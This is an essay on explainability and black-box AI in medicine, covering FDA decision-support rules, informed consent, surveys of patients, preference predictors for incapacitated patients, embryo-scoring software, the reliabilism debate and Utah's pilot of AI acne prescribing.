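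This works best when the doctor can check the reasons herself. If a language model cites a ring-shaped lesion on a brain scan, a radiologist can look for the lesion, and if she finds it, she has a reason for the diagnosis even if the explanation is unfaithful. But a doctor can't check a predicted risk of 25% by examining the patient. If a network based that figure on the hospital ward and the explanation cites the patient's age, she can confirm his age and still be misled about the risk. Ghassemi and colleagues' warning therefore applies most to predictions the doctor can't check herself, which are also the ones for which she most depends on the model.

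### Accuracy for today's patient, understanding for future ones

If testing is the better safeguard, a doctor might not need an explanation at all. Pierce and colleagues, who include kidney and intensive-care specialists, defended a version of this view. A doctor must have good grounds for believing a treatment will help before giving it, and they argued that in daily practice a system's accuracy usually provides those grounds. If the system is more accurate than any other available tool, the doctor is justified in using it even if nobody knows why its inputs predict the outcome.

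Doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. Citrus fruit prevented scurvy among sailors long before anyone knew why. But a convincing explanation can support a harmful treatment. Dopamine makes the kidneys produce more urine, so doctors gave it to patients to prevent acute kidney injury until randomised trials linked it to more kidney injury and more deaths. Busy doctors also have no time to work out the mechanism behind every decision.

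Pierce and colleagues nevertheless thought that medicine has a duty to look for causes, mainly for the sake of future patients. Suppose a network's diagnoses depend partly on which X-ray machine took the picture. This may do no harm in the hospital where the developers trained it, but the network could fail in another hospital, because the machine doesn't cause the disease. Researchers who understand the causes can predict when a pattern will stop holding and develop better treatments. Finding those causes would require experiments and medical theory as well as seeing how the model works, since even a readable formula can consist of correlations.

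A model's accuracy is measured across a group, so it may not hold for the one patient a doctor is treating. Suppose a model is right for 920 of 1,000 patients, including 895 of the 950 without asthma but only 25 of the 50 with it. A doctor who knows only that the model is 92% accurate has no reason to be more careful with an asthma patient. Pierce and colleagues conceded that accuracy justifies using a system across a group of patients but can't reveal its mistakes about an individual. The hospital could publish separate results for asthma, but not for every combination of conditions, because the groups soon become too small to test.

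A further objection is that an accurate prediction doesn't always justify the decision it seems to support. In the asthma case, a doctor who sent a patient home because of an accurate prediction of low risk would have put him in danger. Pierce and colleagues insisted on trials before anyone adopts a treatment based on a causal theory, so they could answer that doctors should also test what happens when they act on a system's advice. That answer seems right, but it makes the standard much stricter, because accuracy on past records would no longer be enough. Many systems have no other evidence in their favour.

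*"Just" accuracy?* argues that when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce care, a fair procedure has to be explainable as well as accurate. Hospitals owe patients this explainability even if the doctor already has all the information she needs.

### The American legal test

US law does not treat accuracy as sufficient for software that seeks to avoid regulation as a medical device. As the FDA (the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices) explains, Congress exempted some decision-support software in December 2016. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

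1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart traces.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables her to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

If software fails a criterion, the FDA may regulate it as a device. The first criterion excludes any network that reads X-rays or CT scans, however transparent it is. Whether other software counts as a device depends largely on the fourth. The FDA set out its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January. The table lists what the FDA recommends that developers provide and what each item requires of the model.

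| Information for the clinician | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and patients | Disclosure |
| The inputs, how to obtain them and why they are relevant | Inputs with a clear meaning |
| The general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation | Disclosure |
| Relevant facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected inputs | A record of the inputs for this output |

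The recommendations are not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways. The recommendations also apply to complex and proprietary software, and the FDA lists machine learning among the methods a developer might describe. The agency says doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient, but warns against overloading them with information.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program suggests what to do after a patient's annual mammogram, using her medical record and the radiologist's findings. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and provided a summary of its performance. It still fails the fourth criterion, for three reasons. The doctor doesn't know exactly which information the program uses. She can't tell whether the training and test cases were independent, or whether they included enough patients like hers,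 such as patients with similar breast density. She also doesn't know which key variables influenced the recommendation.

Another program suggests follow-up care for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily step count. It passes because the doctor sees both inputs, a plain description of the analysis, a comparison with similar patients, and a warning if the step count is missing for some days.

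The test requires less than any of Lipton's three levels. A doctor needs only disclosure, meaningful inputs and some account of what drove the recommendation. A decomposable model could supply that account directly, but a black box with a post-hoc explanation might also pass the test, and none of the FDA's four recommendations calls for evidence that such an explanation is faithful. Even so, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advises companies that the more their software is a black box to clinicians, the more likely the FDA is to classify it as a device. The FDA is still working out how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as language models, and published a discussion paper on them in August 2026.

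The FDA also says that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a doctor would probably not have time to review the basis of its advice. It notes that people are more likely to rely too heavily on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry. Software that raises an alarm for a stroke or sepsis therefore remains a device, however clearly its developers explain it. The pneumonia formula could also count as a device if the FDA considered the decision to admit a patient urgent, even though a doctor can work through the formula in about a minute. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the agency has not clarified which decisions count as "time critical".

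## What patients and families need to be told

A doctor who doubts a risk figure can examine the patient, but the patient usually has to rely on what the doctor tells him. If he is too confused to follow it, his daughter may have to rely on it for him. Doctors normally need informed consent before treating someone, which means the patient agrees freely after receiving and understanding the relevant information. Ursin, Lindner and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence*, asked how much of this information should be about AI.

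### Four levels for informed consent

Ursin and colleagues distinguished four levels of information, each of which answers a question about the AI system and gives the doctor a duty. The last column of the table applies these levels to the invented pneumonia model.

| Level | Question | Doctor's duty | What a doctor might tell the daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Was an AI system used? | Not to deceive the patient | "A program helped us estimate your father's risk." |
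| Intelligibility | How do AI systems generally work? | To explain the general risks of using AI | "Programs like this learn from past patients' records, including any errors in them." |
| Interpretability | How does this particular system work? | To identify its risks for this patient or group | "It ignores asthma, so it may be wrong for people who have it." |
| Explainability | Why did it give this output? | To be ready to defend or challenge the output | "His risk came out at 25% because of his age and confusion." |

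To contest a diagnosis, patients need to know where their own data came from, whose records trained the system, how accurate it was in tests, and how much of the decision a person made. They also need to know which diseases the system can report, because one that recognises only 15 will miss any other.

Ursin and colleagues concluded that doctors must always disclose the use of AI. Doctors should be able to offer the other three levels, but need not provide all of them every time. One rule for deciding what else to provide is to follow the patient's wishes. A patient who knows a lot about computers might ask how the developers tested the system but not why it gave a particular output, while one who knows more about medicine might want only the reasons for the output.

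The other rule is to offer more information when a decision leads to more invasive treatment, is harder to reverse, or could do more harm to the patient's quality of life. If a system detects lung cancer and the patient may need surgery or chemotherapy, all four levels are appropriate. If it estimates a person's age from an X-ray, disclosure is enough. A doctor can follow both rules by offering a full explanation before chemotherapy and letting the patient decline to hear it.

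The age example works only if little depends on the result. An estimate that decides whether a young migrant counts as a child could change his life. Doctors also have to consider what may happen if they do nothing. Sending the 70-year-old home is not invasive, but the decision cannot be reversed if he dies there.

Ursin and colleagues matched their levels to two of Lipton's terms but changed what the terms mean. Lipton's decomposability concerns the parts of one model, but Ursin and colleagues used it for intelligibility, which concerns AI systems in general. A doctor can explain that neural networks have inputs and weights even if nobody knows what any weight in the hospital's network means.

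They classed simulatability under interpretability and used the term to mean an after-the-fact account of how a particular system behaves overall. Such an account doesn't require anyone to work through the model. At that level, they mostly wanted doctors to pass on information about data, tests and limits, which a hospital can disclose about any model.

With these changes, a large network could satisfy all four levels but none of Lipton's three. The hospital could describe the network's training data and test results, then explain a diagnosis with a saliency map, which Ursin and colleagues accepted as a form of explainability. This might be a good way to talk to patients, but it wouldn't show that anyone understands the network.

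### What patients say they want to know

In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72% said it was extremely or very important for doctors to tell them when using AI. The share who wanted to know ranged from 81% for making a diagnosis to 56% for scheduling an appointment. Only 16% said that a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure.

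The European Patients' Forum found in its *AI Survey Report 2026* that 82% of respondents would prefer to hear about the use of AI from their doctor or another health professional, and 93% thought patients should hear about it at the start of their care.

*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 21 members of patient and family advisory councils at a US hospital network and interviews with 20 of them. The members strongly favoured telling all patients how their care involves AI (4.48 on a five-point scale), but were close to neutral about letting patients opt out (3.33). They firmly rejected letting AI alone decide on treatment (1.38).

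Stein and colleagues developed three risk-based tiers from these interviews. For low-risk systems, a written notice, for instance on the hospital's website, is enough. For intermediate-risk systems, such as software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes, the doctor tells the patient and asks for agreement. High-risk systems need informed consent, including a discussion of risks and alternatives.

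Ursin and colleagues' levels describe how much a doctor explains, while Stein and colleagues' tiers also determine how much say the patient has. Stein and colleagues thought that a highly reliable system might need only simple agreement even when the clinical risk is high, but Ursin and colleagues' rule requires a full explanation before major surgery however reliable the system is.

A notice on a website also falls well short of what the European respondents wanted. In Pew's survey, 63% of Americans wanted more say over whether doctors use AI in their care, whereas the council members were lukewarm about opting out. The council members were not typical patients, since 20 of the 21 were white and 17 had a degree. In Pew's survey, 86% of white adults but only 64% of Black adults wanted to know about AI used in a diagnosis.

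Patients can accept AI in their care and still worry about it. Santos Teles et al. (2026) found that 61.5% of cancer patients were comfortable with AI that helps with prognosis, but about half had at least some concern about AI in cancer care, most often about medical errors and losing human contact.

These surveys contain little information about families. Pew asked people about their own care, and Stein and colleagues did not report relatives' answers separately. What relatives need to know depends on whether they must decide for the patient, look after someone who uses a device, or are affected by the result.

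### Deciding whether to stop treatment

About a quarter to a third of adults in hospital cannot make important decisions for themselves when these are due, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. A relative then often decides as the patient's surrogate. One of the hardest decisions is whether to stop treatment that doctors call futile.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) explains that "futility" can mean that a treatment is very unlikely to work, or that it would leave the patient with too poor a quality of life. Sometimes doctors say that nothing more can be done when the main reason is that treatment costs too much. Disputes with families often arise because doctors have not made clear what they expect to happen or why they want to stop treatment.

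Suppose the 70-year-old gets worse and needs a ventilator. A model predicts a 3% chance that he will leave hospital alive, and his doctors propose to withdraw treatment. His daughter needs to know where the 3% comes from. Perhaps the model learned from 100 similar patients, and doctors withdrew treatment from 80 of them, all of whom died. If 3 of the other 20 survived, the overall survival rate was 3%, but the rate with continued treatment was 15%. Even 15% may be too high for her father, because doctors probably continued treating the patients who seemed strongest.

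Prince and colleagues called this problem a self-fulfilling prophecy. AI could make it worse if hospitals retrain a model on deaths that its own predictions helped bring about, so the researchers suggested giving such cases less weight in training. As in the asthma case, the model would not reveal the cause, so somebody has to tell the daughter how doctors treated the patients in the records.

Even if the 3% figure is correct, somebody has to decide how small a chance is too small to continue treatment. A patient who will certainly die without treatment may reasonably want to take a very small chance. The daughter needs to know who set the threshold and whether a shortage of beds affected it. Stein and colleagues similarly warned that doctors might take a high predicted risk of death as proof that treatment is futile, and withhold treatment that would have helped.

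Prince and colleagues acknowledged that black boxes may be poorly suited to these disputes, but argued that greater accuracy could make up for this, especially as doctors can't always explain their own judgements either. That argument is reasonable for the estimate of survival, but people choose the threshold, and they can explain their choice whatever model they use. Prince and colleagues also considered accuracy necessary but not sufficient, and described their paper as largely theoretical.

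How the daughter can use the information depends on where she lives. According to Prince and colleagues, Texas allows a doctor to withdraw treatment as futile after consulting an ethics committee, so she would need the reasons in order to object. In Canada, the surrogate or an independent board makes the final decision, so she might need the reasons in order to decide herself.

### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

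Surrogates are usually supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Prince and colleagues cited research in which surrogates misjudged this in a third to a half of cases. Medical records can be unreliable too. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which the orders in patients' records matched their stated wishes only 30.2% of the time.

Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in various situations, and software would use the answers to predict what a patient of similar age and background would want. The main objection, as *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* puts it, is that decisions should reflect the patient's own values rather than the preferences of similar people.

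A later proposal tries to meet this objection with a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, health records or interviews. Some critics doubted that such a system would be accurate enough. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who made the proposal, replied in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) by pointing to another team's prototype, which used a different kind of machine learning and predicted up to 70.6% of preferences correctly. That is at least as good as typical estimates of surrogates' accuracy, but even at its best the prototype was wrong about three times in ten.

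They also cited a study that built simulations of 1,052 people from interviews and reported about 85% accuracy in predicting their survey answers. This figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would have matched only 68% (0.85 × 0.80). The study therefore doesn't show that a predictor with 85% accuracy is possible, though Earp and colleagues were right that one would beat most surrogates.

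Other critics objected that a language model cannot understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues replied that it could still find evidence for relatives to consider, such as an old email in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. This reply is persuasive because the daughter can read the email and judge how much it matters. The email could justify her decision even if it had no effect on the model's prediction.

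The critics also worried that a surrogate who disagrees with the prediction may feel she has to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues answered that surrogates already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that families could choose not to use the predictor. But that choice does not help much if the doctor has already seen the prediction. Earp and colleagues also suggested that a disagreement might reveal that a surrogate was following her own wishes instead of the patient's, though they admitted it could cause her stress.

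It is also unclear what the system should predict. Earp and colleagues wanted it to identify treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if he would have refused it because of, say, an extreme fear of needles. But the tests they proposed compare its predictions with the choices people say they would make in imagined situations. The system could do well on these tests by predicting choices that people make out of fear, even when those choices conflict with their deeper values.

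*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what an adult patient would have decided from the moral claim that the surrogate should follow that decision. A predictor can help only with the factual question, so the daughter needs to know that its prediction is not an instruction. She also needs to know what data it used, whether her father agreed to that use, and how often such predictions are right.

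People seem fairly open to using patient preference predictors. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier research in which 78.9% of 1,169 people supported using a predictor if they lost the ability to decide, and 15.2% opposed it. Of 26 people who had been surrogates, 21 were in favour. The other five thought surrogates should do what is best for the patient, even if the patient would have chosen differently. Refolo and colleagues knew of only three studies of attitudes, one a survey of doctors, so the evidence from surrogates comes from those 26 people.

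### Looking after someone who uses a robot

Someone who cares for a relative every day needs to predict what a device will do. Suppose the father later has a stroke, and a robot leads him through arm exercises at home. If he succeeds in fewer than six of ten attempts, the robot makes the exercise easier. A daughter who knows this rule can predict that the exercise will become easier if he manages only five.

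*Communicating Complex Decisions in Robot-Assisted Therapy* (Bettosi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes robots whose behaviour is harder to predict because they adapt through reinforcement learning, learning to favour actions that earn a reward. One robot for stroke patients adjusts its distance from the patient, its speed and what it says, and its reward is how well the patient performs. Such a robot might start moving closer to the father because this had improved his performance, and his daughter could easily mistake the change for a fault.

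She doesn't need to work through the robot's model, which might change again by next week. It would help her more to know the fixed limits its designers have set, such as how close it may come, when it must stop and who it calls if he falls. She could rely on these limits even if its other behaviour changed, as long as someone told her when an update altered them. She might also want to ask the robot what it would do in a given situation. The IEEE draft standard includes this ability among its higher levels for users.

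Bettosi and colleagues recommended explaining a robot's decisions when the therapy changes, when something goes wrong or when someone asks, without overwhelming people with detail. They discussed explanations for patients and healthcare staff but did not mention relatives. They did not test their recommendations. A simple test would be to ask relatives to predict what the robot will do, which is called forward simulation.

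### Choosing an embryo

Prospective parents who have fertility treatment may live with an AI system's choice for the rest of their lives. Clinics often create several embryos and must choose which to transfer to the womb. Embryologists traditionally grade embryos by their appearance, and some clinics now also use software that scores images of them. *Two sides of the same algorithm* (Webb, Whittaker and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical trial that found no significant difference in pregnancy rates between the two methods, although the software saved time.

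Suppose the software scores a couple's three embryos at 8.1, 7.9 and 3.2 out of ten. The clinic transfers the first, freezes the second and discards the third. If the choice between the top two was wrong, the couple can still use the frozen embryo later. But they can't recover the discarded one, so by Ursin and colleagues' rule the low score needs the fullest explanation.

The couple should ask how often embryos with similar scores have led to a birth. If the clinic rarely transfers embryos with low scores, it has few results for them and may not know. The couple should also ask what else might affect the score. Koplin, Johnston and colleagues (2024) warned in *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* that software could favour embryos of one sex without anyone intending it. The couple couldn't detect this from three scores, but the developers could by comparing the average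 scores of many male and female embryos.

Koplin and colleagues distinguished whether anyone can understand why the software gave a score from whether patients know the clinic used it. One argument against telling patients is that they have already agreed to embryo selection, and an embryologist still makes the final decision. On this view, using the software is like asking a colleague for a second opinion, which doctors don't usually mention. Stein and colleagues rejected this comparison for medical AI in general, partly because hospitals often supply AI advice that doctors haven't asked for, and partly because patients say they want to know.

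Koplin and colleagues also noted that some patients may object to AI, especially for something as personal as having a child. They saw no good reason to override a strong objection, even one that others consider irrational, just as doctors respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion. Patients can't object to software they don't know about, which is a strong reason to tell them in advance.

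Webb and colleagues interviewed ten patients and ten professionals or regulators in Australia, and both groups wanted clinics to disclose their use of AI. Some patients also wanted to know about its limits and any known biases. *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection* similarly recommends telling couples what role AI plays, what data it uses and how far they can rely on its output. In Webb's study, people in both groups feared that clinics would discard embryos that could have become healthy babies. Most professionals preferred software whose workings they could understand, although some hoped that an opaque model might detect something embryologists had missed.

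The 2023 interviews included only ten patients, all living in one Australian state, so they can't show how common these views are. They did reveal disagreement about who is responsible for mistakes. Professionals mostly held the clinic responsible, while some patients blamed the manufacturer. Couples therefore need to know who will answer for an error, and whether they can refuse the software. A clinic can offer that choice only if it still has an embryologist who can grade embryos without the software.

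## The argument that proven reliability makes a black box acceptable

Suppose a fertility clinic follows its software's advice and discards an embryo that would have become a healthy child. This is a bad outcome for the couple, but the clinic hasn't necessarily wronged them, since a careful embryologist might have made the same choice. An ethical failure means wronging someone, for example by deceiving her or putting her at risk without good grounds. A clinic that chose embryos with untested software would wrong its patients even if every transfer led to a birth.

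Some philosophers argue that using a black box need not wrong anyone if the system has proved reliable. Their argument has four premises:

1. People are entitled to rely on what has proved reliable.
2. Testing from outside can show that a system is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations.
3. The opaque system does better than the available alternatives.
4. Medicine already accepts drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, and judgements that doctors can't fully explain.

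Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defended a version of this argument that they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it usually gives the right dose, doctors are justified in trusting the next one, even if no one can see how the system calculated it.

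Durán and Jongsma listed four kinds of evidence for reliability. Developers can compare a system's results with known solutions and experimental data, check whether the results depend on questionable assumptions in the model, and look at the record of earlier systems. Experts can also judge the results.

They doubted that transparency could serve this purpose. If a second program produces a heatmap to explain a network, a doctor needs some reason to believe that the heatmap shows what the network did, and the second program may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against relying on post-hoc explanations alone, but it is much weaker against a model like the invented pneumonia formula, which a doctor can read without a second program.

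### Relying on what has proved reliable

Durán and Jongsma themselves stressed that a doctor who is justified in believing an output may still not be justified in acting on it. Their example is a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. Suppose it flags 100 babies, of whom 20 will develop sepsis. Doctors who give antibiotics at once expose 80 babies to side effects unnecessarily, while doctors who wait for symptoms delay treatment for the other 20. Both groups can say they are putting safety first, and testing the system's accuracy will not settle which is right.

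An opaque system may also make such choices without anyone noticing. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical system that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation might be based on the assumption that a longer life is worth a great deal of pain, but the patient and her doctor could not find this out.

Durán and Jongsma suggested that such a system should rank several treatments, with information about the risks of each. They blamed the threat to patients' autonomy on a lack of choice, not on opacity. A ranking doesn't fully solve the problem, because somebody has to decide what to rank treatments by. If the system instead estimates survival and side effects for each treatment, the patient can weigh them herself, even if nobody can follow how the network made the estimates.

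Véliz and colleagues also warned of automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate how reliable a decision-support system is, and wondered whether transparency might offer some protection. The experiments so far are not encouraging. Heatmaps did not stop hospital clinicians from following a biased model, and people who could read the apartment-price formula were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes. Complacency is a reason for caution about all automated advice, including advice from readable models.

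In their reply to critics, *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) agreed that doctors need training. At a minimum, doctors should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the quality of the input data. They should also notice when their own skills are declining.

Doctors who overrule a system may make its results worse. Suppose a model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, and doctors overrule it 100 times. If they are right 30 times and wrong 70 times, errors rise to 50 − 30 + 70 = 90. A hospital that wants its doctors to use the model therefore has to test them together.

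### What testing from outside can miss

Testing a system from the outside can find serious faults. Fenech and Buston (2020), in *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, describe a widely used American algorithm that estimated how much care patients would need. Black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score. Anyone with the scores and the patients' health records could find this disparity without looking inside the algorithm.

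But a system that passes every test today may fail later. Véliz and colleagues imagined one that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory has made severe cancer common in one postcode, so the system diagnoses a serious case when a scan from that area is unclear, and it is usually right. Five years later the factory has closed, but the system still makes the same diagnosis.

Suppose 100 patients from the area have unclear scans each year. While the factory is running, 70 of them have a dangerous cancer. After it closes, only 20 do, but surgeons still operate on all 100. The other 80 recover from operations they didn't need, and the hospital records them as successes, so its survival rate may improve.

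Véliz and colleagues argued that only randomised trials would reveal this overtreatment. In such a trial, doctors would treat a randomly chosen group of patients on the system's advice, and researchers would compare them with the rest. Durán and Jongsma replied that their list of evidence was never meant to be complete. They accepted a critic's suggestion to add measures of a system's uncertainty, and they could also add randomised trials.

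The premise survives this reply, but reliability becomes much harder to prove. A trial that finished before the factory closed would have missed the problem, so the hospital would have to keep checking. A doctor who saw a large weight on one postcode in a readable model could ask what explained it and whether the explanation still held, but if the model were an opaque network, perhaps nobody would know that the factory had ever affected its predictions.

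Networks with equal test scores can also perform differently when conditions change, as the research on underspecification showed. The hospital therefore has to test the particular version it will use, in conditions like its own.

Defenders of black boxes respond that hospitals should use a system only for the decisions it has been tested on, just as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. In the asthma case, the model correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. The defenders want developers to test systems on data from several sources and look for conditions in which the systems fail. They also want hospitals to compare each system with usual care in a trial before adopting it, and to repeat the checks afterwards. Together, these steps would give a hospital much better grounds for trust than a single accuracy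 score would.

### Whether a readable model would do as well

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions, partly because readable models can often match their accuracy. Where they do, accuracy is no reason to choose the black box, and the hospital should use the readable model.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) is one of several works that support Rudin's view. It cites an older finding by Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. It recommends starting with simple models and measuring what each increase in complexity gains. But the last 10% can matter. If a complex model finds 900 of 1,000 cancers and a simple one finds 90% as many, the simple one misses another 90 patients.

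The 2026 benchmark *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares interpretable models on 216 datasets. For predicting a number, explainable boosting machines (a kind of additive model) and symbolic regression did best, and ordinary linear models were among the weakest. For choosing between two categories, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the other methods performed similarly. A hospital that has tried only a linear model may therefore be rejecting interpretable models too soon.

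The benchmark compares readable methods only with one another, so it can't settle Rudin's claim. It cites a 2025 study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But the benchmark's own results show a trade-off among readable models, since polynomial regression often predicted better than a plain linear model but is harder to read. Some of the better or more compact models also took up to a hundred times as long to train, which matters little when training takes minutes and mistakes can injure patients.

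All of the benchmark's data came in tables with named columns. The AI agents in Singh and colleagues' study also found accurate and fairly readable models for such data. For tables, Rudin's claim is plausible enough that developers should have to test it before they choose a black box. It is much less plausible for X-rays or free text, where the inputs are thousands of pixels or words that mean little individually.

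Some tasks have no readable model available, such as the diagnostic work done by Microsoft's MAI-DxO. According to Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, the system turns a language model into a virtual panel of clinicians. The panel can ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, and it checks the cost of tests and its own reasoning before going on. People can read this discussion afterwards, but it may not accurately reflect the calculations that produced the diagnosis.

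In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of the system in *Science*. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system diagnosed 80% correctly and the physicians 47%.

*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticized an earlier version of the comparison because its 21 physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The new study partly addresses this objection by allowing textbooks and internet searches. Physicians without references got 22% right, according to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), so these resources added 14 percentage points, but the physicians still scored 47 points below the system.

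The same report cites another objection, from the technology site TechCrunch, that the study tested internists and general practitioners, whereas specialists or teams would handle cases this hard in a real hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. A correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to better treatment. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

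A separate study in *Science* supports the same conclusion. According to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), OpenAI's o1, by then an old model, consistently did better than physicians in the study, including on real emergency cases. epocrates suggests using such models for second opinions until researchers have tested them on new patients.

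These results make it hard to insist that hospitals wait for transparent systems. Suppose an opaque system misses 20 of 1,000 serious illnesses, and doctors working without it miss 50. A hospital that refuses the system because nobody understands it has to justify missing 30 more illnesses. Defenders of black boxes conclude that a general preference for simpler models can wrong patients. This argument is strong where trials have measured the difference in patients' health, but tests on simulated cases can't measure that difference.

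### Drugs that nobody understood

Doctors treated scurvy with citrus fruit before anyone knew why it worked. They also prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and lithium has stabilised patients' moods for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. If doctors may give these drugs because trials show that they help, it seems inconsistent to reject a well-tested AI system because it is opaque.

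Breast cancer surgery, like the use of dopamine for the kidneys, shows the danger of preferring a good explanation to good evidence. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies, which remove the breast and much of the surrounding tissue, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

Véliz and colleagues pointed out that aspirin always works the same way, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. They also pointed out that people decide how an algorithm works, whereas nobody decided how aspirin would.

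A hospital can remove much of the first difference by using a fixed version of a model and testing each update as if it were a new drug. The world around the model can still change, as in the factory example, but this happens with drugs too. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic even though its chemistry stays the same.

The second difference matters more for whether anyone has been wronged. Nobody knew how aspirin worked in 1900, so no manufacturer could have sold a version with a known mechanism. A company that sells a black box may have had a readable model that worked just as well, or may not have looked for one. If the black box then harms a patient through a fault that people could have seen in a readable model, the patient can reasonably complain about the company's choice.

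The comparison with aspirin also holds only if the model has been tested in a similar way. Trials of aspirin measured whether patients who took it had less pain, which is a much stronger test than checking a model's accuracy on old records.

### Doctors who can't explain their own judgement

Experienced doctors often reach a diagnosis without being able to say exactly how. Fenech and Buston called the human brain a black box too, because people easily invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. Durán and Jongsma report that Zerilli and colleagues rejected the assumption that medical AI must be more transparent than people. Zerilli and colleagues also denied that others can effectively inspect human decisions. They considered it a double standard to demand more of an algorithm than of a doctor.

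Durán and Jongsma applied similar reasoning to responsibility. Doctors are responsible for how they use MRI scanners, even though they don't fully understand them. But a physicist can explain how the scanner produces an image, while nobody can fully explain how a large neural network produces a diagnosis. The comparison shows that the doctor doesn't have to understand the system herself, but it leaves open whether the hospital needs someone who does.

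The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh have defended a double standard, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One reason to treat them differently is that a patient can question a doctor. Fenech and Buston saw this as part of the difference between human and algorithmic black boxes, because a conversation lets the patient explore the parts of a decision that matter to him. Language models can now hold such a conversation too. Their explanations of their own answers are often misleading, but people's are too, and the difference is therefore smaller than it was in 2020.

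Scale is a better reason. Suppose 200 doctors each see 50 patients with a certain rare condition, and one doctor always misses it. She misses 50 patients, and colleagues who later see some of them may notice the error. If all 200 doctors rely on a model that always misses it, 10,000 patients go without a diagnosis, and a second opinion based on the same model would not help. That makes it reasonable to demand more evidence about the model than about any one doctor. The evidence could come from wider testing or from transparency, so scale alone doesn't show that the model has to be readable.

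### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot that Utah approved in October 2026 shows what outside checking can look like. A company called Nolla Health offers an app whose AI can issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

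| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a sample every week |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes state rules for a company for twelve months. It requires the company to follow the safety measures in its proposal and allows it to share data with state-vetted outside auditors. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and may not suggest that the state endorses its product. These conditions would work equally well for a readable model and a black box.

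The liability rule gives injured patients someone to hold responsible even when no doctor has seen their case. Fenech and Buston thought liability should shift from doctors towards manufacturers as systems become more autonomous, and Utah's agreement fits that principle.

The staged review should catch common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the first 100 patients would be affected, and about a 61% chance that none of the first 500 would be. From the 101st patient on, a physician may find a mistake only after the patient has started using the cream.

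The standard that reviewers compare the AI with also matters. *Utah Clears World's First Autonomous (Acne) Prescriptions without Doctors* (Responsibility2nd, 2026), a news summary reposted on an internet forum, reports the company's claim that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. Agreement is useful evidence, but it can't reveal mistakes that the AI and the clinicians share. Clinicians may also agree too readily if they see the AI's choice before making their own. The company would have to follow up with patients to find out whether their skin improves.

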